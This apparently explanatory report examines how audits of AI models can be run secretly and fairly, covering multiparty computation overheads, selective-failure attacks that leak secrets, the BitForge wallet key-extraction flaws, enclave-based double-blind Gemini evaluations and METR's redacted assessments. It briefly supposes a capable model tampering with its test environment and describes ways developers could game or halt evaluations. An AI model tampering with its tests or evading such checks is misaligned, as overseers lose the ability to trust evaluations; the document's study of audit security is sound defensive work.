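Arc's checks on a single prediction take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but still only seconds for the small models and a few minutes for BERT. One prediction by the AlexNet variant took more than 30 hours with hashing over a simulated long-distance network. The customer's receipt is 720 bytes with Arc and 608 bytes with hashing. With separate commitments, it is 11 gigabytes for BERT.

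In Arc, Lycklama and colleagues accept ordinary security with abort for training and predictions, but they require identifiable abort for audits because malicious parties could otherwise block an audit without repercussions. They wanted outsiders to be able to identify the cheater too, but judged the overhead of the available protocols prohibitive. Only the operators of the servers that run the audit can identify the cheater, so a regulator would have to operate one of those servers or rely on the operators' report.

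The published audit times don't include the time needed to identify a cheater. Arc first runs each audit with a faster protocol that offers only security with abort. If that run fails, the servers repeat it with a slower protocol that identifies the cheater, and the commitments ensure that everyone enters the same data again. A developer gains little by halting the first run, since only the person who requested the audit receives the result, and halting the second run would expose the developer.

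Arc's tests also used three servers, any two of which could have pooled their shares and read the model. Lycklama and colleagues chose this setting because it allows the fastest protocols, and they expect a computation between two parties to have higher overhead. They considered audits of BERT with malicious servers over a long-distance network close to the limit of current techniques, and didn't time them.

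### The price of naming a cheater

Protocols for dishonest majorities are usually compared with SPDZ, a 2012 protocol that keeps inputs private as long as one party is honest but offers only security with abort. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the protocol of Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, which names every cheater, takes roughly 800 times as long as SPDZ. This was one of the protocols Lycklama and colleagues were referring to when they said public identification takes too many resources. The 2025 paper also estimates that a 2022 version of the protocol, which replaced the slow commitments with lattice-based ones, takes about 20 times as long as SPDZ with two servers.

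Rivinius reduced the factor further. In that protocol, clients hand their inputs to a group of servers, and every share the servers publish carries a tag. After the run, the servers publish the keys, and anyone can check that

tag = key × share + a pseudorandom number.

Multiplications took about 4.2 times as long as in SPDZ on a local network and 2.4 times as long over a long-distance network. A laptop needed 21 nanoseconds to check a tag and 1,309 nanoseconds to check the matching encrypted value from the preparation phase. At that speed it could check a billion tags and their matching encrypted values in about 22 minutes, so a regulator wouldn't need special equipment.

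For one task, adding up many clients' data, the protocol was 2.3 times as fast as SPDZ in the preparation phase and up to 18% faster afterwards, because the public tags reduce the work needed for clients to enter data and receive results. Reviewers for the IACR reproduced Rivinius's results. Someone designing Arc today would have less reason to give up public identification.

If only the participants need to know who cheated, the overhead can be lower still. Cohen and colleagues attributed the high overhead of earlier protocols to general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs and other heavy tools. *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, 2024) avoids these tools by using the same pairwise check values as ordinary protocols. The protocol adds a replay after a failure, but if the failed check concerns a secret input, only the parties that received the check values open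 their random numbers, so a developer's weights would stay secret.

Baum and colleagues compare their protocol with Le Mans, an efficient protocol without identification, by counting messages. Both need the same basic material for each multiplication, but to identify cheaters, each party in the new protocol sends an extra 2(*n* − 1) numbers per multiplication, where *n* is the number of parties. That is two numbers in a two-party audit, four if a regulator joins and 198 in a group of 100, so the overhead matters much more for large groups than for an audit. They also estimate that Cohen's vindicating release adds roughly 50% overhead to the preparation phase, while their own method adds almost no communication there as long as nobody cheats. A cheater can still increase communication by forcing the others to broadcast all their private messages.

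Protecting a regulator against collusion between the developer and the auditor also adds overhead. Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014), in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation*, showed how the parties can produce a public proof of the result during the run. The main phase of their protocol takes about twice as much work as that of SPDZ. Baum and Zok (2026), in *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head*, replaced the heavy preparation and public-key commitments of that approach with lighter tools, and their commitments need only a hash function. But the proof is about the result, so a regulator has nothing to check if the developer halts the run before there is a result.

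### False reports of a failed check

A party can halt a run by going silent or by claiming that a check failed. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) deals with the second case in a simpler task, in which two servers add up model updates from many clients, such as phones, without seeing any single update. In Elsa, an earlier system for the same task, a server could falsely report that a client's data had failed a check, and the other server couldn't tell whether the client had sent bad data or the report was false.

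TAPAS includes a signed binding phase before the servers start summing. If the run stops, the honest parties can identify the cheater by comparing each party's later claims with what it signed.

TAPAS was also 17.5 times as fast as Elsa and 93 times as fast as Prio, an older system, with updates of 262,144 numbers each. Much of the speedup comes from dividing the work unevenly between two servers. Each client sends its encrypted update to one server and a short key to the other, which only has to add up the keys. In one of the two versions of TAPAS, though, protection against dishonest servers makes the second server's work grow with the size of the updates. These speeds are a poor guide to the speed of AI audits, because adding numbers is far easier than running a model on them.

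### Helpers that make a run fair

Asterisk, a protocol from 2024, achieves fairness against any number of cheaters by using a helper that follows the rules and colludes with nobody. *One Proof to Rule Them All* (Brüggemann, Nof and Schneider, 2026) uses a trusted dealer in a similar role. The parties run a fast protocol for semi-honest parties and then produce a single proof that all of them followed it, where earlier methods needed one proof per party. For a million multiplications, this added 0.7% to the communication and 34% to the running time over a long-distance network. The 34% is the extra time needed to catch false messages and doesn't include any time needed for fairness. The protocol ran 2.5 times as fast as Asterisk over the long-distance network and 11.9 times as fast on a local network.

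Wang and colleagues also timed what happens when a server cheats. In their protocol, the servers hold encrypted copies of each other's shares, and a helper holds the decryption keys. If a server cheats or refuses to open its share, the helper publishes that server's key. The others decrypt the missing share, one of them adds it to its own, and the computation continues without a restart. This makes the protocol fair, and with *n* servers it guarantees a result against up to *n* − 2 cheaters. With *n* − 1 cheaters, the helper would have to publish so many keys that the last honest server could read the input, so the protocol stops.

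In a test with three servers running a small neural network, the protocol took 0.227 seconds per input, about 63 times as long as the 0.0036 seconds that SPDZ needed. When one server cheated, the others recovered its share in 0.096 seconds. Recovery and the rest of the computation together took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than a run without cheating, because two servers have less to coordinate than three.

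An auditor might accept a slowdown of that size in exchange for a verdict that no single server can block. The protocol is riskier for the developer, because the helper has all the keys and every server has all the encrypted shares, so the helper and any one server could together read the weights. The protocol also assumes that whoever supplies the inputs is honest. An auditor can't assume that of a developer, so an audit would need a check against a commitment like the one in Arc.

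Wang and colleagues also ran a logistic regression that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. Each case took 0.077 seconds, compared with about 0.005 seconds for protocols that offer only security with abort. The model was as accurate as the same model without encryption. The servers computed only a weighted sum, and the client did the rest unencrypted.

With a smaller model and servers in three American regions, their protocol took 0.018 seconds per case, while the others took 0.36. It processes many cases in one batch, which spreads the network delay across them. An audit with 1,000 prompts could benefit in the same way.

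### Answers the developer can't match to questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, avoid running the model inside a secure computation at all. They want to stop companies from giving auditors special treatment, and cite a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, and deleted the adverts that those searches would find. Their protocol hides which questions matter:

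1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The developer runs its model on all of them in the ordinary way and commits to the table of answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the questions and retrieves those answers without showing the developer which ones it is reading.
4. The auditor works out the verdict from the sample.

The third step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor encrypts a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position it wants, and the developer multiplies its table of answers by this list without being able to read it. This multiplies every answer except the chosen one by zero, and the auditor decrypts the result.

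After some preparation, one retrieval took 1.09 milliseconds from a table of 128 kibibytes, 28 milliseconds from one of 128 mebibytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. A thousand retrievals from the 128-mebibyte table would take about half a minute. The size of the model doesn't affect these times, so the method could work for the largest models in use. The developer would have to generate many more replies, though, such as 20 times as many if the auditor samples 1,000 questions from 20,000.

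Godinot and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no classifiers to see whether a developer could hide that its model favours one group. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, a developer can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. To catch such changes, the auditor includes check questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from the public version of the product.

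In one test, the developer wanted to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups in predictions about criminal defendants. In an ordinary audit, it had to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 check questions caught it 68% of the time. With a hidden sample from 2,778 candidates, the developer changed 156 answers and the auditor caught it 90% of the time.

The improvement depends on how cautious the developer is. Those 156 changes remove the whole gap, which makes a pass very likely. A developer that accepts an even chance of passing needs only about 78 changes, or 2.8% of the candidates. This is the same proportion as in the ordinary audit, so the auditor would still catch the developer only 68% of the time.

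Because only the auditor receives the verdict, this audit gives the developer no new information on which to base a halt. But the developer knows its own answers to all the candidate questions before the first retrieval, so it can predict the verdict better than it could if the prompts were secret, and refuse to continue. Godinot and colleagues don't address refusals because they assume a regulator can impose the protocol.

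The developer could make a late refusal harmless by depositing the table of answers with an independent host, which would then handle the retrievals. The host would see the answers but not the weights, so the developer would risk much less than if it deposited the model itself.

The developer knows the whole list, so Godinot and colleagues consider encrypted computation on the auditor's private questions a stronger alternative, but too computationally demanding for now.

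### From 85 million parameters to a trillion

The largest model in any of these secure computations is Arc's BERT, with 85 million parameters. Leading AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their best models secret, but Kimi K2, which Moonshot released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 12,000 times as many. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, or piece of a word, and the text determines which ones. A secure audit would have to hide that choice because it reveals something about the prompt. The simplest way to hide it is to compute with all trillion parameters.

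The message counts of Baum and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much communication identification alone would add. In a two-party audit, each side sends two extra numbers per multiplication, or 16 bytes at eight bytes per number. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a trillion multiplications per token, so each side would send an extra 16 terabytes per token. At 12 gigabits per second, the speed of Arc's local network, this would take about three hours. For 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each, it would take almost 70 years.

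Protocols that multiply whole matrices at once send far less data, so a real audit needn't take that long. But the published timings don't show how much time such methods would save on a large language model, because all the tested models are small and return a label or a number. A chatbot generates each token of its reply from the ones before it, so the two sides would have to exchange messages hundreds of times per reply. The program that grades the replies would also have to run inside the secure computation, and it may be a language model too.

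The researchers also controlled all the machines in their tests, and any cheating was part of the experiment. Their timings show the time needed to name a developer that halts an audit, but they can't show whether a developer with a failing model and a product to launch would mind being named.

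## Halts that leaked secrets in deployed systems

Cryptocurrency wallets are among the few products that already use secure multiparty computation to protect something people want to steal. Many wallets keep half of the payment-signing key on the customer's phone and half on a company's server, which is meant to force a thief to break into both. In 2023 researchers showed that, for several of these products, an attacker who had broken into one could work out the other half of the key by rigging signing attempts and watching which ones failed.

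### How a failure gives away a bit

In a selective failure attack on a garbled-circuit audit, the developer corrupts one of the two keys for a single bit of the auditor's prompts and learns that bit from whether the run fails. If the auditor's secret is 256 bits long and the developer can target a new bit in each run, 256 runs reveal the whole secret.

Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, prevent this by splitting each bit of the auditor's input into several random bits whose exclusive-or is the original bit. With three pieces, the auditor encodes a 0 as 000, 011, 101 or 110, and a 1 as 001, 010, 100 or 111, choosing among the four at random. If the developer spoils the 1-key for one piece, the run fails half the time, whatever the real bit is. The developer learns the most by spoiling the 1-keys for all three pieces. The run then fails three times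 in four for a 0 and every time for a 1. This difference of 1/4 halves with each additional piece, and with 40 pieces it is about one in 550 billion.

The auditor can then complain openly about a spoiled key, because the failure is almost independent of the prompts. Splitting each bit into 40 pieces would make the auditor's input 40 times as long, but Lindell and Pinkas also give a more compact encoding. According to *On Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer and Its Variants*, splitting no longer appears to work with standard garbling techniques when the parties run the same computation many times, as they might for 1,000 separate prompts, so they need a modified form of oblivious transfer instead.

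The developer could also garble the wrong computation. To guard against this, the auditor asks for many garbled copies, opens and checks about half of them at random, and evaluates the rest. A single bad copy has an even chance of escaping the check. *Fast Cut-and-Choose Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2013) describes a bad copy that outputs garbage if the first bit of the other party's input is 0 and the correct result if it is 1. If the auditor stops because two copies disagree, it reveals that its first bit is 0. Splitting the bit doesn't help here, because the bad copy receives all the pieces and can recombine them. The bad copy could also test for something more useful, such as whether any prompt is about nerve agents.

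In the older defence, the auditor takes the result that most copies give and carries on as normal. Lindell calls this an "absurd situation", since the auditor knows that the developer is cheating and can't react. His own protocol adds a small second computation, which gives the auditor the developer's entire input if the auditor has proof that two copies disagreed. The auditor then works out the result alone, and the developer can't tell whether this happened. To keep the chance of successful cheating to one in a trillion, the new protocol needs 40 copies instead of about 125.

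In an audit, the developer's entire input is the model. The threat of exposing it would be a powerful deterrent, but a bug in an honest developer's own software that made two copies disagree could also expose the weights.

Silent defences are also hard to combine with identifiable abort. If the auditor finishes the run and then reports the cheating to a regulator, the developer learns the bit when it hears of the report. The auditor could delay the report until it has retired the prompts, when the bit no longer matters.

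### The wallets that kept signing

The best-documented deployed case involves Lindell17, a signing protocol that Yehuda Lindell published in 2017. The customer's device and the wallet company's server each hold a share of the signing key. In one common arrangement, the device prepares an encrypted partial signature, and the server decrypts it, completes it and checks that the result is valid. If it isn't, the protocol requires both sides to stop signing.

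Some wallets ignored that instruction or implemented it badly. According to Fireblocks' *Lindell17 abort vulnerability technical report*, an attacker who controls the device can send a message that leads to a valid signature only if a chosen bit of the server's share is 0. The attacker learns the bit by checking whether the payment appears on the blockchain. If the server keeps signing after failures, the attacker can repeat this for the next bit. Extracting every bit this way takes 256 attempts, but about 200 are enough because a computer can find the remaining bits by trial and error. In wallets where the customer's device completes the signature, an attacker who controls the server can extract the customer's share in the same way.

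The instruction to stop provides nearly all the protection. Each bit of a random key is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if the server stops permanently at the first failure, an attacker learns two bits on average. The chance of learning more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

The security proof also depends on stopping, because it uses an imaginary service that reports whether each signature attempt was valid and must halt at the first invalid one. In the acknowledgements of the journal version, *Fast Secure Two-Party ECDSA Signing* (2021), Lindell thanks Rosario Gennaro for pointing out that the service has to halt. A wallet that keeps going after an invalid attempt is therefore running a protocol that the proof doesn't cover, even if every message is computed correctly.

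Wallet companies had a reason to continue after a failed signature, because a wallet that stops permanently can lock customers out of their money. Fireblocks describes this as a dilemma between locked funds and leaked key bits. But an invalid signature at this step should occur only if someone is attacking or the software has a serious bug. If a company records invalid signatures separately from time-outs, it can stop after an invalid signature without locking out every customer with a poor connection.

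Fireblocks, which also sells wallet technology, found the flaw in the ZenGo wallet in the spring of 2023 and then confirmed it in Coinbase's Wallet as a Service, a toolkit for other companies. Fireblocks (2023) announced it that August under the name BitForge, together with flaws in two other signing protocols, GG18 and GG20. In *Small Leaks, Billions Of Dollars*, Makriyannis and Yomtov (2023) count 16 affected vendors or libraries and report extracting keys from two vendors' production environments in tests.

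Coinbase and ZenGo fixed their software before the announcement and told Fireblocks that they had checked and found no exploited wallets. Coinbase told the news site Unchained that its consumer wallet had not been affected. Reports disagree about whether Binance, also on the list, had fixed its software. SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover ‘BitForge’ vulnerability affecting multiple crypto wallets* (2023) lists it among the companies that had applied fixes, while *New BitForge cryptocurrency wallet flaws lets hackers steal crypto* (2023), from Hong Kong's computer emergency team HKCERT, lists it as still vulnerable.

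For the Lindell17 flaw, Fireblocks recommends either using a patched version or adding a mechanism that prevents an attacker from extracting more bits after the first failed transaction. The alternative is to require a zero-knowledge proof with the last message from the party that doesn't complete the signature. That party then can't send a rigged message without being caught, and the other party rejects a bad proof whatever its own key share is.

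### Setups that outlived a failed check

Other wallet software leaked secrets through oblivious transfer, a sub-protocol that gives a receiver one of two values without showing the sender which one. Oblivious transfer is slow, so programmers run a few transfers once, as a setup, and use faster cryptography to generate as many more as they need from those. A check catches most cheating by the receiver, but whether it passes can depend on a few secret bits of the sender's setup. Cryptographers chose the parameters so that a cheater can't learn enough from one run to do harm.

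Wallet programmers wanted to reuse the setup for every signature. *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an unnamed product in which a cheater could learn a few bits of the setup from each failed check, eventually recover all of it, and then derive the signing key. Academic papers had discussed the leak but hadn't made clear what a programmer should do after a failed check. Most of the public libraries Trail of Bits examined only reported that a check had failed, and just one warned against running the protocol again. The remedy is to exclude the cheater and discard the setup.

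More than a year later, OSV's *Taurus multi-party-sig has OT-based ECDSA protocol implementation flaws* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded a similar problem in another signing library. Reusing the setup leaked one secret bit per run to a malicious participant. Researchers at Coinbase, whose own toolkit had leaked bits the year before, reported the flaw.

Participants can exclude a cheater only if they know who it is. Silent Shard, a signing library from the company Silence Laboratories, crashed when it detected certain kinds of cheating. Trail of Bits' *What we learned reviewing one of the first DKLs23 libraries* (2025) explains that, without a known culprit, the participants could blame everybody, which might leave too few of them to use the key, or blame nobody, which would let the cheater continue until it had extracted the key. Silence Laboratories replaced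 the crash with an error message that identifies the party to ban.

A ban can also hit honest parties. The contents list of the full review by Trail of Bits (2024) includes a fault in which inconsistent session numbers made honest parties ban each other. Wallet protocols also still need repairs. *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* (Varlakov, 2025) disclosed two more flaws in what may be the most widely used wallet protocol.

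### From signing keys to prompts and weights

The wallet cases show that companies with money at stake can start from a protocol with a published proof and still mishandle failures. They don't show how often anyone would try such an attack on an audit, since the documented attacks were tests by researchers. An attack on an audit would also be slower. A wallet server may answer hundreds of requests automatically, while a secure run of a large model could take hours or days, with people on both sides watching.

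The secrets also differ in that a signing key is of little use until the attacker has nearly all of it, while a few bits about the prompts may be useful immediately. If the developer knows that the auditor is using one of 1,000 public prompt sets, ten bits are enough to identify the set.

A malicious auditor could rig its messages so that the developer's software fails only for certain weights. Whether a run fails would reveal one bit, so stealing a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take 16 trillion runs. An easier target would be a short secret that protects the weights, such as a reused oblivious-transfer setup. In a garbled-circuit audit, knowing that setup could give the auditor both keys for every bit of its own input, which would let it evaluate the developer's garbled model on any prompts it chose without the developer noticing. The developer therefore has as much reason as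 the auditor to insist on a fresh setup after a failed check.

### Limits on failed runs

A sound protocol leaks nothing through failures, so a limit on failed runs protects against mistakes in the software. Suppose an auditor plans to use the same secret prompts on 20 versions of a model. If it retires the prompts at the first failed check, there are 21 possible histories, since the failure can come in any of the 20 runs or not at all. The developer can then learn at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, from the pattern of failures, which would narrow 1,000 equally likely prompt sets to about 48. If the auditor waits for a third failure, there are 1,351 possible histories, or 10.4 bits, enough to single out the right set. With no limit, the developer can learn up to 20 bits. If it also receives the verdicts, it can learn more from them.

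The auditor has to count halts for as long as the same prompts and setup are in use. Fireblocks warns that a patient attacker can spread its attempts over a long period, while users retry because they assume the system is unstable. An auditor that restarts the count for each audit or each day could miss the same pattern.

Both sides should log every failed run, with the check that failed, the secrets in use and the signed messages that led to the failure. They should count time-outs separately, because a connection that drops at random reveals nothing about the prompts. If a check fails, they should discard the setup and find the cause before running anything else.

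Using fresh prompts after a failure protects the auditor's secrets, but it could also help a developer that restarts runs to get a better score. Giving the verdict only to the auditor largely resolves this conflict. The auditor still needs a reserve of unused prompts, which in the running example means 1,000 for each replacement.

If one failed check ended the audit for good, a developer that expected a bad verdict could avoid it by sending a single faulty message. The limit on failed checks should therefore apply to the secrets and not to the audit. After a failed check, the auditor would retire the exposed prompts and setup, record who caused the failure if the protocol can establish it, and require a new run on the same committed weights.

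## AI evaluations so far and who could stop them

In the trials published so far, AI companies and outside evaluators who wanted to keep secrets from each other have used enclaves, which are fast enough for a large language model. Most evaluations don't use an enclave, and in those the developer has more ways to stop the evaluation and knows more about the result when it does.

### A rehearsal with public data

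In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed a mutually secret evaluation with the help of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of one of its own, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the two sides reached agreement. Each side posted fake files in the same format as its real ones. A researcher used the fake files to write the test code, which staff on both sides reviewed and signed. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud then fetched the real files, ran the code, sent the result only to the researcher and shut down. Both sides could read a log of every action.

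With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Either organisation could have ended the trial by not signing, but neither had anything to gain from that because the model and the questions were public. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. A later prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, also used a public model, Llama 3.1.

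### The Gemini tests

Two evaluations in 2026 had real secrets on both sides. On August 27, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

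AVERI took its prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The tests ran on a machine in Google's cloud with a protected Nvidia H100 chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give the procedure:

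1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software it expects.
3. Each side uploads its secret files and its code. It may black out parts of the code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
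4. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to the recipients the two sides chose beforehand, which can be one of them or both.

In its test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither prompts nor replies in either evaluation. So AVERI learned much more than a pass or a fail, and Google learned nothing about the outcome from the run itself. The technical report doesn't include the model's scores.

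Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article, and give no timings of their own. As in the 2024 trial, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The pilot had three acknowledged weaknesses. The first concerns the approved list. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have been too much work for a pilot, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of Google's own software running in the enclave. Second, outsiders can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs private signing keys. Third, the tests relied on Google's services to sign and verify the fingerprint.

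This last dependence matters more here than in most uses of enclaves, because the cloud company was also the developer under test. That weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave, which is that the cloud company and the chip maker have little reason to conspire against a customer.

### How a Gemini test could have stopped

Google or the evaluator could have prevented the tests from running by refusing to approve the other's code. A developer could easily explain such a refusal, since concern for its weights is a good reason to reject code it doesn't fully understand. After approval, the host of the enclave could still have switched it off, which Trask and colleagues call the host's one special privilege. They don't say which side hosted the Gemini tests, but Google's cloud division could have cut the power in either case. Google's verification service was another possible point of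 failure, because an evaluator that couldn't get a valid fingerprint would have had to withhold its prompts.

Switching off an enclave also makes its data unrecoverable. The enclave creates a key to encrypt its memory when it starts and destroys that key when it stops. The keys for any data on its disk exist only in that memory, so they are lost too. An evaluator couldn't recover the replies from before the halt, and an investigator couldn't learn from the machine how the test had been going.

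Trask and colleagues don't say what a halted run would mean. Their procedure sets no deadline for approval or completion, and no rules about who must report a halt or whether the evaluator may start again. They also don't describe a public commitment to the weights, which would keep a developer from returning with a changed model. The only halt they discuss is automatic. They suggest that if a highly capable model tried to tamper with its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. The model would have caused that halt, but from outside it could look much like a power cut.

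The pilot still achieved its aim, which was to show that two organisations would trust an enclave with their secrets. But a regulator that wanted to use the same system on an unwilling developer would have to write all the missing rules.

### What the developer knows when it stops

The table compares an ordinary evaluation, run through the developer's own interface, with a double-blind test in which only the evaluator receives the result.

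| Moment | What the developer can know in an ordinary test | What it can know in a double-blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Before agreeing | Its own test results and the evaluator's reputation | The same |
| During code review | Usually there is no such step | Also the visible parts of the evaluator's code, and any sample prompts made up for compatibility checks |
| During the run | Every prompt and reply so far | If it controls the machine, how long the run has taken and how hard the chip is working |
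| After the last reply | All the prompts and replies, which it can grade itself | The total running time |
| After the evaluator reports to it | The findings | The findings |

In an ordinary test that allows 20 unsafe replies, a developer that grades the replies as they leave its servers knows at the 21st that the model has failed, and could withdraw access before the evaluator finishes. Contracts often forbid the developer to keep or inspect the prompts, and Isaac and colleagues say such arrangements have long kept prompts confidential, but the evaluator can't check whether the developer has obeyed.

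The double-blind column is much better, though the running time may reveal something about the result. A model that refuses a dangerous request usually writes a short reply. Suppose refusals average 50 tokens and harmful answers average 800. A test of 1,000 prompts then produces 65,000 tokens if 20 replies are harmful and 95,000 if 60 are, so the second run takes nearly 50% longer. A developer that had seen the number of prompts in the evaluator's code and knew the typical length of its model's replies could make a fair guess at the result before the run ended. Trask and colleagues warned of a related leak in their account of the 2024 trial: the timing of messages between chips could expose details of a model. An enclave could hide the running time by padding all replies to the same length or by always finishing at a fixed hour, though both waste computing time.

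If Google's uninspected code had been able to send signals out of the enclave, Google could have followed the test as closely as an ordinary one. Nobody has suggested that it did. But AVERI's assurance on this point rested partly on Google's good faith, which a double-blind test is supposed to make unnecessary.

Only the evaluator received the result. Sending it to both sides would have brought back the fairness problem that enclaves without trusted clocks can't solve. Google therefore had its most informed chance to stop after the run, when somebody told it the findings. The contract, not the enclave, determines what a developer can do at that point.

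### Access that runs out

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit an evaluator's access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the advice of 39 experts to identify seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and "access persistence". The report, which Google helped to fund, recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

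Time limits make sense as a security measure, but they also let a developer end a test without visibly deciding to. Suppose an evaluator has access for ten days, loses four of them to technical faults on the developer's side and runs out of time with a third of its prompts unused. The developer hasn't broken any promise, and it can cite a launch date to decline an extension. If it has been watching the replies, it can base that choice on the likely result. An agreement could prevent this by adding lost days automatically and requiring the evaluator to publish how much of the planned test it completed.

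Hurel and colleagues also describe how restricted access weakens evaluations from the start by denying evaluators the information they need. A developer that gives evaluators too little information may never have to stop an evaluation.

### Permission to publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has published the terms of several of its engagements. The terms differ a good deal in how much the company could suppress.

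Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments, but none to its conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but it doesn't show how many other reviews a company has blocked. Without some notice of a veto, readers can't distinguish a blocked review from one that nobody wrote.

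For a broader report in May 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which pieces of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control. They could therefore remove a fact, but not the judgement METR based on it.

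How much a redaction matters depends on what it covers. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers have to take Sato's word for that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

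Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the six-person team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic says this is because some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power.

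### METR's redacted assessment

METR had to apply these terms within weeks. It wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which required looking inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

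In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

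METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. It noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

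Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, but that other reasonable methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. An outsider with only these published numbers could conclude that growth sped up slightly or that it nearly tripled. METR had more evidence, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure about it.

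A redaction of this kind does less damage than a halt, after which no verdict is published. METR published its verdict but withheld the evidence. A cryptographic audit would also reveal only the verdict, but anyone could check from the proofs that an agreed program had computed it correctly. METR's verdict is a judgement by experts, which outsiders can't check without the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra also noted that researchers still have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Without one, evidence that outsiders can examine is more useful than another expert's opinion.

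Anthropic knew METR's findings when it chose what to redact, so in principle it could have removed the most damaging evidence. There are two reasons to doubt that it did. Its stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because competitors would want details of how the company speeds up its research. METR was also able to publish critical findings, which a company intent on suppressing bad news would have tried to prevent. In a companion paper on the same terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

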